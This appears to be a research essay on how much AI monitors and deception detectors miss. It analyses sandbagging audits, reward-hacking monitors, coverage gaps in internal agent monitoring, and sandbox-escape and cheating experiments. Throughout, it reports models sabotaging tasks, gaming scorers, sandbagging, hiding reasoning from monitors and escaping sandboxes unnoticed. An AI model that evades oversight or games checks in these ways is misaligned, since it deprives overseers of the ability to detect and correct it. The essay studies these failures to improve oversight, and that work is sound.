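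Returning to an earlier point in a conversation can itself cause a selection effect. If the tester abandons conversations in which the model mentions a test, the last version of each conversation will show less awareness of being tested than the model expressed overall. The researchers therefore reported results for the last version, for any version and for the average across versions. They acknowledge that the tester may sometimes have ended up with a conversation in which the model showed awareness that the tester missed.

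They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident of escaping detection. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe later simulations in which leading models covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened next, some of which AISI's test did not produce. The scenarios were different, so these findings do not contradict AISI's, but they make it risky to generalize from AISI's clean result.

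### How much should a clean record change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the answer if one can estimate the chance of a clean record from a model that does misbehave. Let q be the probability, before the test, that a model is prone to some kind of misbehavior. Suppose such a model would try it once during the test, and let r be the detector's recall for that kind of misbehavior. If there are no false positives, the probability that the model is prone to misbehavior after a clean result is:

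q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)]

If q is 10% and recall is 0.8, a clean result lowers the probability to 2.2%. If recall is only 0.05, a clean result lowers it to just 9.5%, because the detector would miss 95% of attempts and a bad model would be almost as likely as a good one to produce a clean result.

More attempts help if the detector has an independent chance to catch each one. With n attempts, the term 1 − r becomes (1 − r)ⁿ, so about 32 attempts at a recall of 0.05 provide as much evidence as one attempt at a recall of 0.8. But misses often have a common cause. If there is a 30% chance that the detector cannot recognize this kind of misbehavior at all, the probability of misbehavior cannot fall below about 3.2%, however many attempts pass without a detection.

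Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further. Suppose that a model prone to misbehavior would attempt it in only a quarter of tests because it usually recognizes that it is being tested. With a recall of 0.8, the test has only a 20% chance of exposing the model, and a clean result lowers the probability that the model is prone to misbehavior from 10% to 8.2%.

A clean scan is better evidence that no misbehavior occurred when the search has high recall, meaning that it finds most of the real cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2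 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

The second search is much better evidence than the first, partly because it found all four known cases. But even if those four were a random sample of all such cases, finding all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a recall as low as 47%. The four cases were also unusually alike, since all occurred in evaluations built by the same partner.

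### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes partly from a clean record that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The first claim in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outline of the argument, many of the later claims depend on this one. These later claims rest on taking the lack of observed severe misalignment as evidence that it is rare, which makes sense only if the models could not easily have hidden it. In the formula, the first claim amounts to saying that r is high.

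Anthropic's evidence includes tests in which models were bad at reasoning without leaving traces and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert abilities might hide them in such tests, and adds that evaluation awareness would undermine the assessment most if a model were dangerously misaligned. That is the case that matters for Bayes' rule, because 1 − r describes what a misaligned model would do. Showing that awareness has little effect on well-behaved models would not show that it has little effect on misaligned ones.

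Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. Partly for this reason, it rated the overall risk "low" even though its individual claims suggested "very low." It also argues that a model would probably need many harmful actions to cause a catastrophe, and that monitors would see at least one. This argument fails if the model's misbehavior always looks harmless to the monitors.

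In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

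A reader can agree with the conclusion and still doubt the methods. If q is already 1%, a clean result from a detector with a recall of 0.05 only lowers it to 0.95%, which is low almost entirely because q started low. In METR's case, the risk starts low in large part because limited capabilities make a catastrophe harder to cause. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and a clean record cannot make up for the loss if recall is poor.

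METR had relied more on a clean record in March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a good test for harm that outsiders would notice, but it is much less likely to reveal subtle sabotage inside a company. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had already raised the possibility that misaligned reasoning could go unseen in Anthropic's evaluations.

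The October review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. The reviewers did not have that access, so they could not use it to check how much Anthropic's monitors had missed.

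## Can a deception detector be validated on the deception it is meant to find?

Researchers could estimate a deception detector's recall directly by running it on known examples of deception and counting how many it catches. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the right examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. This includes a model that hides its hacking skills so that its developer will release it, but not one that is merely wrong.

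A deception detector is any method of estimating whether a model is deceiving someone. Some detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Others are judges, which are language models that read a transcript, with or without the chain of thought. Researchers can also question the model afterwards, either by asking whether it lied or by asking unrelated yes-or-no questions and looking for a pattern in the answers that suggests it did.

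Testing a deception detector requires labeled examples. Researchers can produce them by instructing models to lie, giving them deceptive roles, or training them to deceive. They can also collect real cases that somebody noticed, but this sample excludes the deception that nobody noticed. Suppose people notice 20% of real deception, and a detector catches 90% of those cases. Its recall on all real deception could be anywhere from 18% to 98%, depending on how it performs on the unnoticed cases. Testing on more noticed cases would not narrow that range.

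### Is the example really deception?

With instructed and scripted examples, researchers know what they asked for but not how the model understood it. Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which an example's label can be wrong.

Behavior that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden misleads its owner about needing the toilet, perhaps without any idea of what the owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably just learned to respond to the name. An experimenter could test for this by varying what the target of the deception seems to believe and checking whether the behavior adapts.

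The model may also be writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret agent who guards classified documents and must answer the president's questions about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which MASK would label dishonest, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write prompts like those in MASK, it very often said an AI researcher would.

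Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, although a simple request to stop role-playing had almost always worked with the MASK prompts. They concluded that Gemini's belief about its identity had probably changed, in which case its false statements were sincere.

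Wrong labels can lower or raise a detector's score. If 30% of the supposed lies in a benchmark are sincere or fictional, a perfect lie detector will flag none of those and appear to have 70% recall. A detector that responds to role-play would score well on a benchmark full of role-play and might catch nothing in real use.

Some researchers set intent aside and look for lies, which they define as statements the model believes to be false. Lies are easier to produce in an experiment than strategic deception, but labeling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Others label a case deceptive if the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models. But this method labels all unstated deception as honest, so a detector that finds only stated plans would get a perfect score.

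### Why attacking the detector can spoil the test

Adaptive attacks, like those in jailbreak tests, are a good way to test a monitor meant to prevent a specific harm, such as an agent copying a company's model to an outside server. The attackers can check whether the copy arrived. If it did, the monitor failed, regardless of what the agent intended.

A classifier for intentional misbehavior has no such check, because the same outcome can be deliberate or accidental. Suppose an agent writes code with a security hole and notes in its reasoning that the hole will help it escape. The note makes the intent clear, so attackers who want to get the transcript past the classifier will start by deleting it. The remaining code could then be an honest mistake, and if the classifier passes it, nobody can tell whether the classifier was wrong.

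As attackers try harder to fool a deception detector, it becomes less clear whether the examples that get past it are deceptive. The right label depends on the agent that produced the transcript, and in a test this is often a helpful model following the attackers' instructions. But a capable deceiver would also leave out any note revealing its intent, so the cases that are hardest to label may be the ones that matter most.

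Testers can avoid judging intent by testing for flaws they already know about. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors had 90 minutes to examine the code and logs of machine-learning experiments, with help from an AI assistant and an AI-written audit report. The researchers scored the auditors against a list of known problems in each experiment, and the auditors struggled even with this help. Such a test is a useful measure of how well people find sabotage, but a detector of deceptive intent would need a different test.

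### Probes and questions

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of a model instructed to be honest or deceptive. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at AISI and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses. One of the original study's scenarios has the model play a trading bot that can lie to its boss about an insider trade, so the doubts about role-play apply here too.

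Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a benchmark covering several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how the benchmark's lies are labeled. In one part, a reply counts as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. In other parts, the model falsely claims ignorance when someone with harmful aims asks it a question, or it contradicts its established description of itself. Probes and the unrelated-questions method both performed near chance in many settings.

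Bad labels may explain some of these failures. In an early version of one part of the dataset, the user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and demanded a single letter in reply. Smith and colleagues found that the model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Such answers are hardly deceptive, because the model disclosed what it was doing. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset, but Cooney and colleagues still report mislabeled cases from this type of question. The kinds of lie also differ in too many ways for the results to show whether recall falls as lies become subtler.

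Cooney and colleagues then built two new tests. In the first, prompts pushed each model to lie about trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The researchers tested four detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between detector accuracy and model capability.

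This is good evidence against the idea that lies by more capable models are always harder to detect. But the researchers did not ask the models to hide their lies in the chain of thought, which more capable models might do better. Labeling errors could also explain some of the trend. A weak model is more likely to get a trivia question right by luck, and its later wrong answer would then be labeled a lie when it was only a mistake.

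The second test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide a behavior. For example, some invented academic citations when asked about AI safety, and others did worse on math questions in English than in other languages. The models discussed the hidden behavior in their reasoning but denied it when asked directly.

The table shows the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest replies that a detector correctly passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures in parentheses are recall minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points, calculated by doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting 1.

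| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on the 2025 method | 0.85 (70 points) | 0.52 (4 points) |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 (70 points) | 0.50 (0 points) |
| Probe used after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 (62 points) | 0.65 (30 points) |

The first probe still gave a randomly chosen trained-in lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply about 75% of the time, compared with 91% for prompted lies. A better threshold would therefore recover some of its accuracy, but the testers would need suitable examples to set it.

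Training only partly explains why the detectors' scores fell. Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to hide their beliefs about the user's gender, one of the behaviors the team had trained into other models. The first two detectors performed near chance on these prompted lies too, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The third detector scored 0.85 on the prompted lies, which suggests that training caused its decline.

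The fourth detector, a judge that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had removed any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, so the judge had written evidence in every case, which they acknowledge gave it an advantage. The experiment shows that good results on simple prompted lies do not always carry over to other lies. All 13 models came from two closely related base models, so the results can't show how detection of trained-in lies changes with capability.

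### A game with hidden underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. It could lead a developer to release a model whose dangerous abilities the tests had not revealed. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied it with an auditing game, in which one team prepared models and another tried to identify the sandbaggers. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says the researchers evaluated ten detection methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the second team could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the harmless ones.

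The researchers did not estimate recall because the game used only ten specially trained models and one detection team. Even if the team had caught ten sandbaggers out of ten, recall could have been as low as 74% at 95% confidence. A method's success in later analysis, when the researchers knew the answers, was also not strong evidence that it would have worked in the game. The result shows that a serious attempt to find trained-in sandbagging can fail, but not whether subtler sandbagging or more capable models are harder to catch.

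### AI auditors reading agents' logs

MALT, a dataset that METR (2025) built from its own tests, is one of the main sources of labeled examples for judges that read long agent transcripts. It includes 103 natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent tries to get a good score by bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints. METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack," and using some automated classification. People then reviewed every case. Cases of reward hacking with plausible scores and none of those words were therefore less likely to enter the dataset.

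METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage tasks without getting caught. The model often mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit out those mentions. In one case, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task." The edited reasoning looks like deliberate sabotage, although Claude was following instructions.

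At a 5% false-positive rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) reports a pilot study that repeated these tests with GPT-5 and several newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging.

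The improvement on reward hacking from 87% to 98% may not mean much, because in a set of 103 cases it is only about 11 cases. Newer auditors don't explain it, since GPT-5 was also the best monitor in METR's study.

Sandbagging was harder to catch than reward hacking, but the comparison mixes instructed cases with natural ones. METR's test of monitors without access to the chain of thought is more informative. Removing access made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the agent's code, but made sandbagging harder to detect. Recall therefore seems to fall when the monitor sees less of the evidence. METR warns that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model, and that its results may overestimate how well monitors perform. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the instructed sandbagging, so the data can't show whether a more capable model's sandbagging would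 be harder to detect.

Detectors sometimes miss obvious cases, though. One agent, asked to make a program faster, instead made the scorer's clock run a thousand times too slowly and labeled this a "performance trick" in its code. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, also found that which cases are hardest depends on the detector. Its four stronger judges classified 98% to 100% of reward-tampering cases correctly but did worst on a small set in which agents exploited their environment. A weaker judge, GPT-5 Nano, classified only 58% of the tampering cases correctly and did better on other kinds.

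Auditors can also accept a bad explanation. METR's investigators used AI to analyze the Hugging Face incident, and Hall and Thompson quote them as finding that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent it was reviewing. This could be a serious weakness against an agent that writes its reasoning to persuade a reader, but no agent in MALT had learned to do that.

High recall also came with many false alarms. OpenTools reports 3,000 for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-positive rate and 98% recall, this ratio would arise if about 3% of runs contained misbehavior. If only one run in a thousand did, reviewers would get about 50 false alarms for each real case.

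Reducing false alarms can greatly reduce recall. In an early trial, researchers set a classifier for intentional misbehavior to flag about 0.1% of ordinary transcripts. At that threshold, it caught 7% of METR's natural reward hacking. Its recall on synthetic cases ranged from 0% to 85%, and was very low for some of the cases where the agent concealed its aims. These figures are rough because three transcripts determined the threshold and the researchers had barely tuned the classifier. They fit the claim that recall falls as deception becomes subtler, but only for deception that the researchers wrote themselves.

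### Is trained-in deception a good enough stand-in?

The case for using trained models is that waiting for natural examples is worse, because dangerous deception would have to happen and somebody would have to notice it. Researchers who train a hidden behavior into a model know that it is there even if no detector finds it. Detectors developed on simple cases might also work on more complex ones, as often happens in machine learning.

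How closely the deception used to test a detector must resemble the deception it is meant to find depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. For the weak hope, it may be enough that the detector helps catch a trained model carrying out a harmful task, whatever the model believes.

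To support the strong hope, testers have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or might have learned to give that answer automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing trained models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Showing that a model holds such a belief is itself a form of lie detection, so testers can use only lies that some method can already reveal in at least some setting.

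Measured recall also depends on how the testers trained the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 models trained to have 14 kinds of hidden behavior and not to confess to them. Auditors had more trouble when the training against confession was stronger, and tools that read a model's internals helped mainly with the models that were easier to audit. A developer who tested a detector only on those easier models would overestimate how well it works.

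Testers also cannot assume that a detector will generalize. *AutoMonitor-Bench* trained a small monitor on 153,581 examples of misbehavior that were relatively easy to construct. The training helped mostly with similar cases and much less with unfamiliar, more implicit ones.

Trained-in deception would be more convincing if the hidden belief affected what the model did in situations it had not been trained on. Cooney and colleagues asked models that secretly believed the user was a woman to translate sentences into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. Across a range of such questions, models built on the older base model acted on the hidden belief 60% of the time, and those built on the newer one 78%. Agents allow more checks of this kind because their actions can contradict their statements. Ideally, the evidence for the belief would also come from something the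 detector has no access to, so that the detector would not have the advantage the chain-of-thought judge had.

Researchers could then give small and large models from the same family the same hidden belief, train them to conceal it to different degrees, and measure the detector's recall while varying only model size or only the degree of concealment. This would test whether recall falls with capability or subtlety, at least for trained-in deception. Repeating the test with several training methods would show whether the result depends on how the deception arose.

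The hardest test would be to train models against the detector itself, which Cooney and colleagues consider an important next step. Researchers would then have to recheck the hidden belief, because such training can hide misbehavior without removing it, as happened in OpenAI's experiment with penalized reasoning.

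## How much do monitors of working agents miss, and is it the worst part?

monika_j and Hobbhahn write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026) that monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, have become the main way AI companies oversee the agents working inside them.

A monitor can miss misbehavior because it never receives the activity, or because it reads the activity and classifies it as harmless. Improving the monitor helps only with the second problem, so wider coverage is needed too.

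monika_j and Hobbhahn therefore propose that outside evaluators test these as separate claims. A company would have to show that monitors cover every setting where it uses agents internally, and that they would detect an agent that went rogue there. It would also have to show that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which is harder if a monitor and an agent come from the same model and might share the same faults.

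### Activity that no monitor sees

The most detailed public estimate of coverage comes from OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week examination of the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, done partly to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system covered. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried it out in July and August 2026. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

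METR estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through the Responses API, an interface through which programs send requests to OpenAI's models, was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, Cross reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (2026). METR said this range was very uncertain in both directions. For internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the estimate was 99.2%. Monitors therefore could not see 6% to 25% of the Responses API traffic and 0.8% of the Codex traffic.

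These figures limit how much misbehavior a monitor can catch. A monitor that catches 80% of the misbehavior in the runs it reads would catch about 79% of all misbehavior in Codex traffic and 60% to 75% in the other channel. At the low end of METR's range, even a perfect monitor would miss a quarter of the misbehavior.

This calculation assumes that misbehavior is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. If monitors covered 90% of traffic and misbehavior were five times as common in the remaining 10%, about 36% of all misbehavior would be unmonitored. If the company instead monitored its riskiest work first, the unmonitored share of misbehavior would be less than 10%. The estimates for OpenAI do not show which case is closer to the truth. The attack on Hugging Face is a discouraging example, since no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in the evaluations where it began.

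The estimates are also out of date. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they describe the system on and before July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it, and that the exercise did not establish what the expanded system covers. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that the researchers also found weaknesses in the system, and that OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

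Gaps in coverage can also be accidental. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access to outside systems missed the transcripts containing the fourth case, and Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic's second search had a narrower gap. Claude reviewed only the transcripts that the first stage had flagged for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. That filter makes sense for finding attacks on outside systems, which need an internet connection, but it would miss most misbehavior that stayed inside Anthropic's own network.

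### Activity that a monitor sees and misjudges

Coverage is relatively easy to measure because a company can count the runs its monitor received, but recall is much harder to measure. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure false negatives on real traffic, meaning cases its monitor read and wrongly passed as harmless. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

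Human reviewers normally read only what the monitor flags, so companies test recall on synthetic cases instead.

An August 2026 study examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each session contained "monitor evasion," which the researchers defined as an agent weakening or skipping a check on its own work without the user's permission. One example is merging code into the main version of a project without the required review. The study found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions.

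The researchers particularly wanted to avoid false positives among the severe cases, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol skeptically review every case that the first judge had flagged as severe. It wrote the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. This was a sensible way to remove false positives, but it could not find severe cases that the first judge had missed.

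The table shows how two very different situations could produce the same result in 1,000 sessions. Only the 1.9% comes from the study.

| | First judge misses half | First judge misses none |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases that occurred | 40 | 20 |
| Cases the first judge flagged as severe | 30, of which 20 were real | 30, of which 20 were real |
| Cases left after the second check | 19 | 19 |
| Reported rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
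| Actual rate | 4% | 2% |
| Recall after both checks | 47.5% | 95% |

The second judge receives the same 30 cases in both columns, so it cannot distinguish the columns, a problem called verification bias. The researchers also compared their results with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts, which could reveal some misses. But if severe cases occur in about 2% of sessions, a random set of 100 would contain only about two, far too few to estimate recall.

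The rules for grading severity could add to the undercount. A case qualified as severe if it had serious consequences or if the agent's conduct was flagrant, and the transcript had to contain strong evidence of either. When the evidence was unclear, the judge had to answer "not severe." One kind of evidence for flagrant conduct was reasoning in which the agent acknowledged the rule it was about to break, so an agent that broke the same rule without writing about it would be less likely to be labeled severe. The researchers also had trouble detecting lies of omission, because a judge has to check the whole transcript to establish that something is missing.

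The 1.9% includes misbehavior that agents disclosed as well as misbehavior they hid. An agent that told the user it had skipped a check still counted if the user had not approved this beforehand. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because they contained explicit review rules that the agent could break. Many other sessions required no review, so agents had no review to evade.

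### Do stronger agents escape more often?

Researchers can measure recall directly if they set up the misbehavior themselves. In January 2026, METR published early results from a test that varied the strength of both the agent and the monitor. Each agent received an ordinary main task and a side task, and had to complete the side task without the monitor detecting it. The monitor had information about only the main task. The six main tasks included looking up election results and completing a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing software with a known security flaw.

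METR set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs in which the agent had no side task. It measured a model's strength by its time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks the model can complete about half the time. Agents with longer time horizons completed side tasks uncaught more often, and monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks. When the monitor could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent succeeded.

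If that pattern holds, monitors should miss more when agents improve faster than monitors do, not simply because AI improves. A company that monitors its newest agent with an older model should therefore expect more misses. It could use the newest model as the monitor too, but it would then be trusting the model it is trying to check.

METR's main measure combines the ability to complete a side task with the ability to avoid detection. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of completed side tasks, whichever agent it is watching. An agent that completes 50% of its side tasks succeeds uncaught in 10% of runs, and one that completes 90% does so in 18%. The stronger agent appears better at escaping the monitor, although the monitor's recall is the same for both.

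METR therefore also looked separately at the runs in which the agent completed the side task. On average, monitors caught GPT-5 in 52% of these runs without access to its reasoning and in 80% with access. Access made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors also caught it very often without them, which left less room for improvement.

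METR describes the work as early-stage. The set of tasks was small, and the agents weren't specially trained to hide what they did. Most of them behaved very suspiciously, often discussing the side task openly. Agents that were better at concealment might get past the monitors more often, but the monitors might also improve with better instructions.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a more recent report from AISI, describes how monitoring is weakening and states that some of the decline was faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives the main figures.

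In one experiment, AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor reviewed their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32%, so the rate did not rise with every new model.

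AISI got the 45% figure by testing a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off and a monitor that could see the model's actions but not its reasoning. The figure also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those, it got out unnoticed in about 16% of runs. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of what a model could do if it were willing, but the result does not show how often the model would try to leave a sandbox without being asked.

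The 45% is a share of all attempts, not of successful exits, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate. The other 55% of attempts presumably include some that the monitor caught and some in which the model failed to get out. The monitor missed half of the exits if Mythos 5.2 got out in 90% of its attempts, and all of them if it got out in only 45%.

The rise from 15% to 45% has the same ambiguity. The monitor might have missed half of the exits for both models, with the earlier model getting out in 30% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%. That would account for the entire increase. More unnoticed exits are a problem either way, but the figures do not show whether the monitor's recall fell, or by how much.

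A monitor that could also read the agents' reasoning might have caught more exits, as happened with GPT-5 in METR's test. But that only helps if models write their reasoning down. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve some math problems that AISI estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

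Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so a company that tells its agents they are monitored may have less evidence to examine.

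These findings concern the conditions for catching misbehavior, and most monitoring may still work well. In May, Taylor, the December report's first author, expressed the personal view that AI systems that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught, but that today's conditions may make this unusually easy.

Better conduct could also make up for weaker monitoring. Models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). But suppose that agents misbehave 50 times a month instead of 100, while the monitor's recall falls from 90% to 70%. The monitor will catch 35 cases instead of 90 and miss 15 instead of 10. A company that counted only detected cases would see a 61% fall, even though undetected cases had grown by half.

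### Why a flat rate of detected cheating is hard to interpret

AISI's July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, found no clear connection between capability and detected misbehavior. It examined tests in which models try to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. A model cheats if it breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted scope to reach its goal. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, so the study is better evidence of how they behave by default than the sandbox experiment is.

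A language-model monitor reviewed the full record of each run. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs, but the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI suggests that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

However, AISI warns that the monitor may have missed some cheating, so the rates are lower bounds. A lower bound for each model doesn't show whether the true rates follow a trend. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for a detected rate that stays at 9%.

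| Explanation | True rate, weaker → stronger model | Recall, weaker → stronger model | Detected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10% → 10% | 90% → 90% | 9% → 9% |
| Cheating increases and gets harder to detect | 10% → 20% | 90% → 45% | 9% → 9% |
| Cheating decreases and gets easier to detect | 20% → 10% | 45% → 90% | 9% → 9% |

Suppose AISI knew that the monitor caught at least 80% of cheating by every model and had no false positives. A detected rate of 9% would then mean a true rate between 9% and about 11%, which would leave little room for a hidden trend. AISI did estimate the monitor's false-negative rate, using examples of cheating that people had found by hand. But those examples exclude cheating that people failed to recognize, and an overall rate does not show whether the monitor misses more cheating by stronger models.

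AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing estimates of a model's capabilities. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone uncaught in those published results. The manual review is a valuable extra check, but AISI wouldn't know about a cheat that fooled both the monitor and the reviewers.

Two other ways of finding cheating worked poorly. When AISI asked models about their conduct, they did not reliably acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention it either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about the specific action that counted as cheating. A monitor that reads only reasoning therefore has a gap in coverage, even if it receives every transcript.

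### Are complex or harmful attempts easier to catch?

In AISI's sandbox experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the exits that required the most complex actions, 凤凰网 reports. This is the reverse of what one might expect if monitors mostly missed the worst misbehavior. It fits the argument that each additional step gives a monitor another chance to detect something.

METR's January test suggests something similar. With GPT-5 as the monitor, agents almost never got away with the longer, more obvious side tasks, such as running a tool that looks for security weaknesses. Most of the side tasks it missed were small ones that METR thought a person would also have found hard to spot. But METR found no convincing relationship between how long a side task would take a person and how easily monitors caught it, which it suspected was due to limitations in the test.

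In many of the misses in METR's test, the monitor identified that the agent had done something unrelated to its main task but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. This error should be less likely with a plainly destructive action, such as deleting a database, than with an odd but harmless one. That would not hold for an action whose harm depends on facts outside the transcript.

A more complex exit is also not necessarily more severe, since a simple exit from a weak sandbox could lead to more harm than a complex exit from a strong one, depending on what the agent can reach afterwards. AISI's result does suggest strengthening the sandbox until only complex exits remain possible. Fewer agents would then get out, and the monitor would be more likely to detect those that did.

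Serious attempts can also set off alarms separate from the monitor. In AISI's cheating study, a configuration error made one model's task impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to gain access to AISI's testing infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

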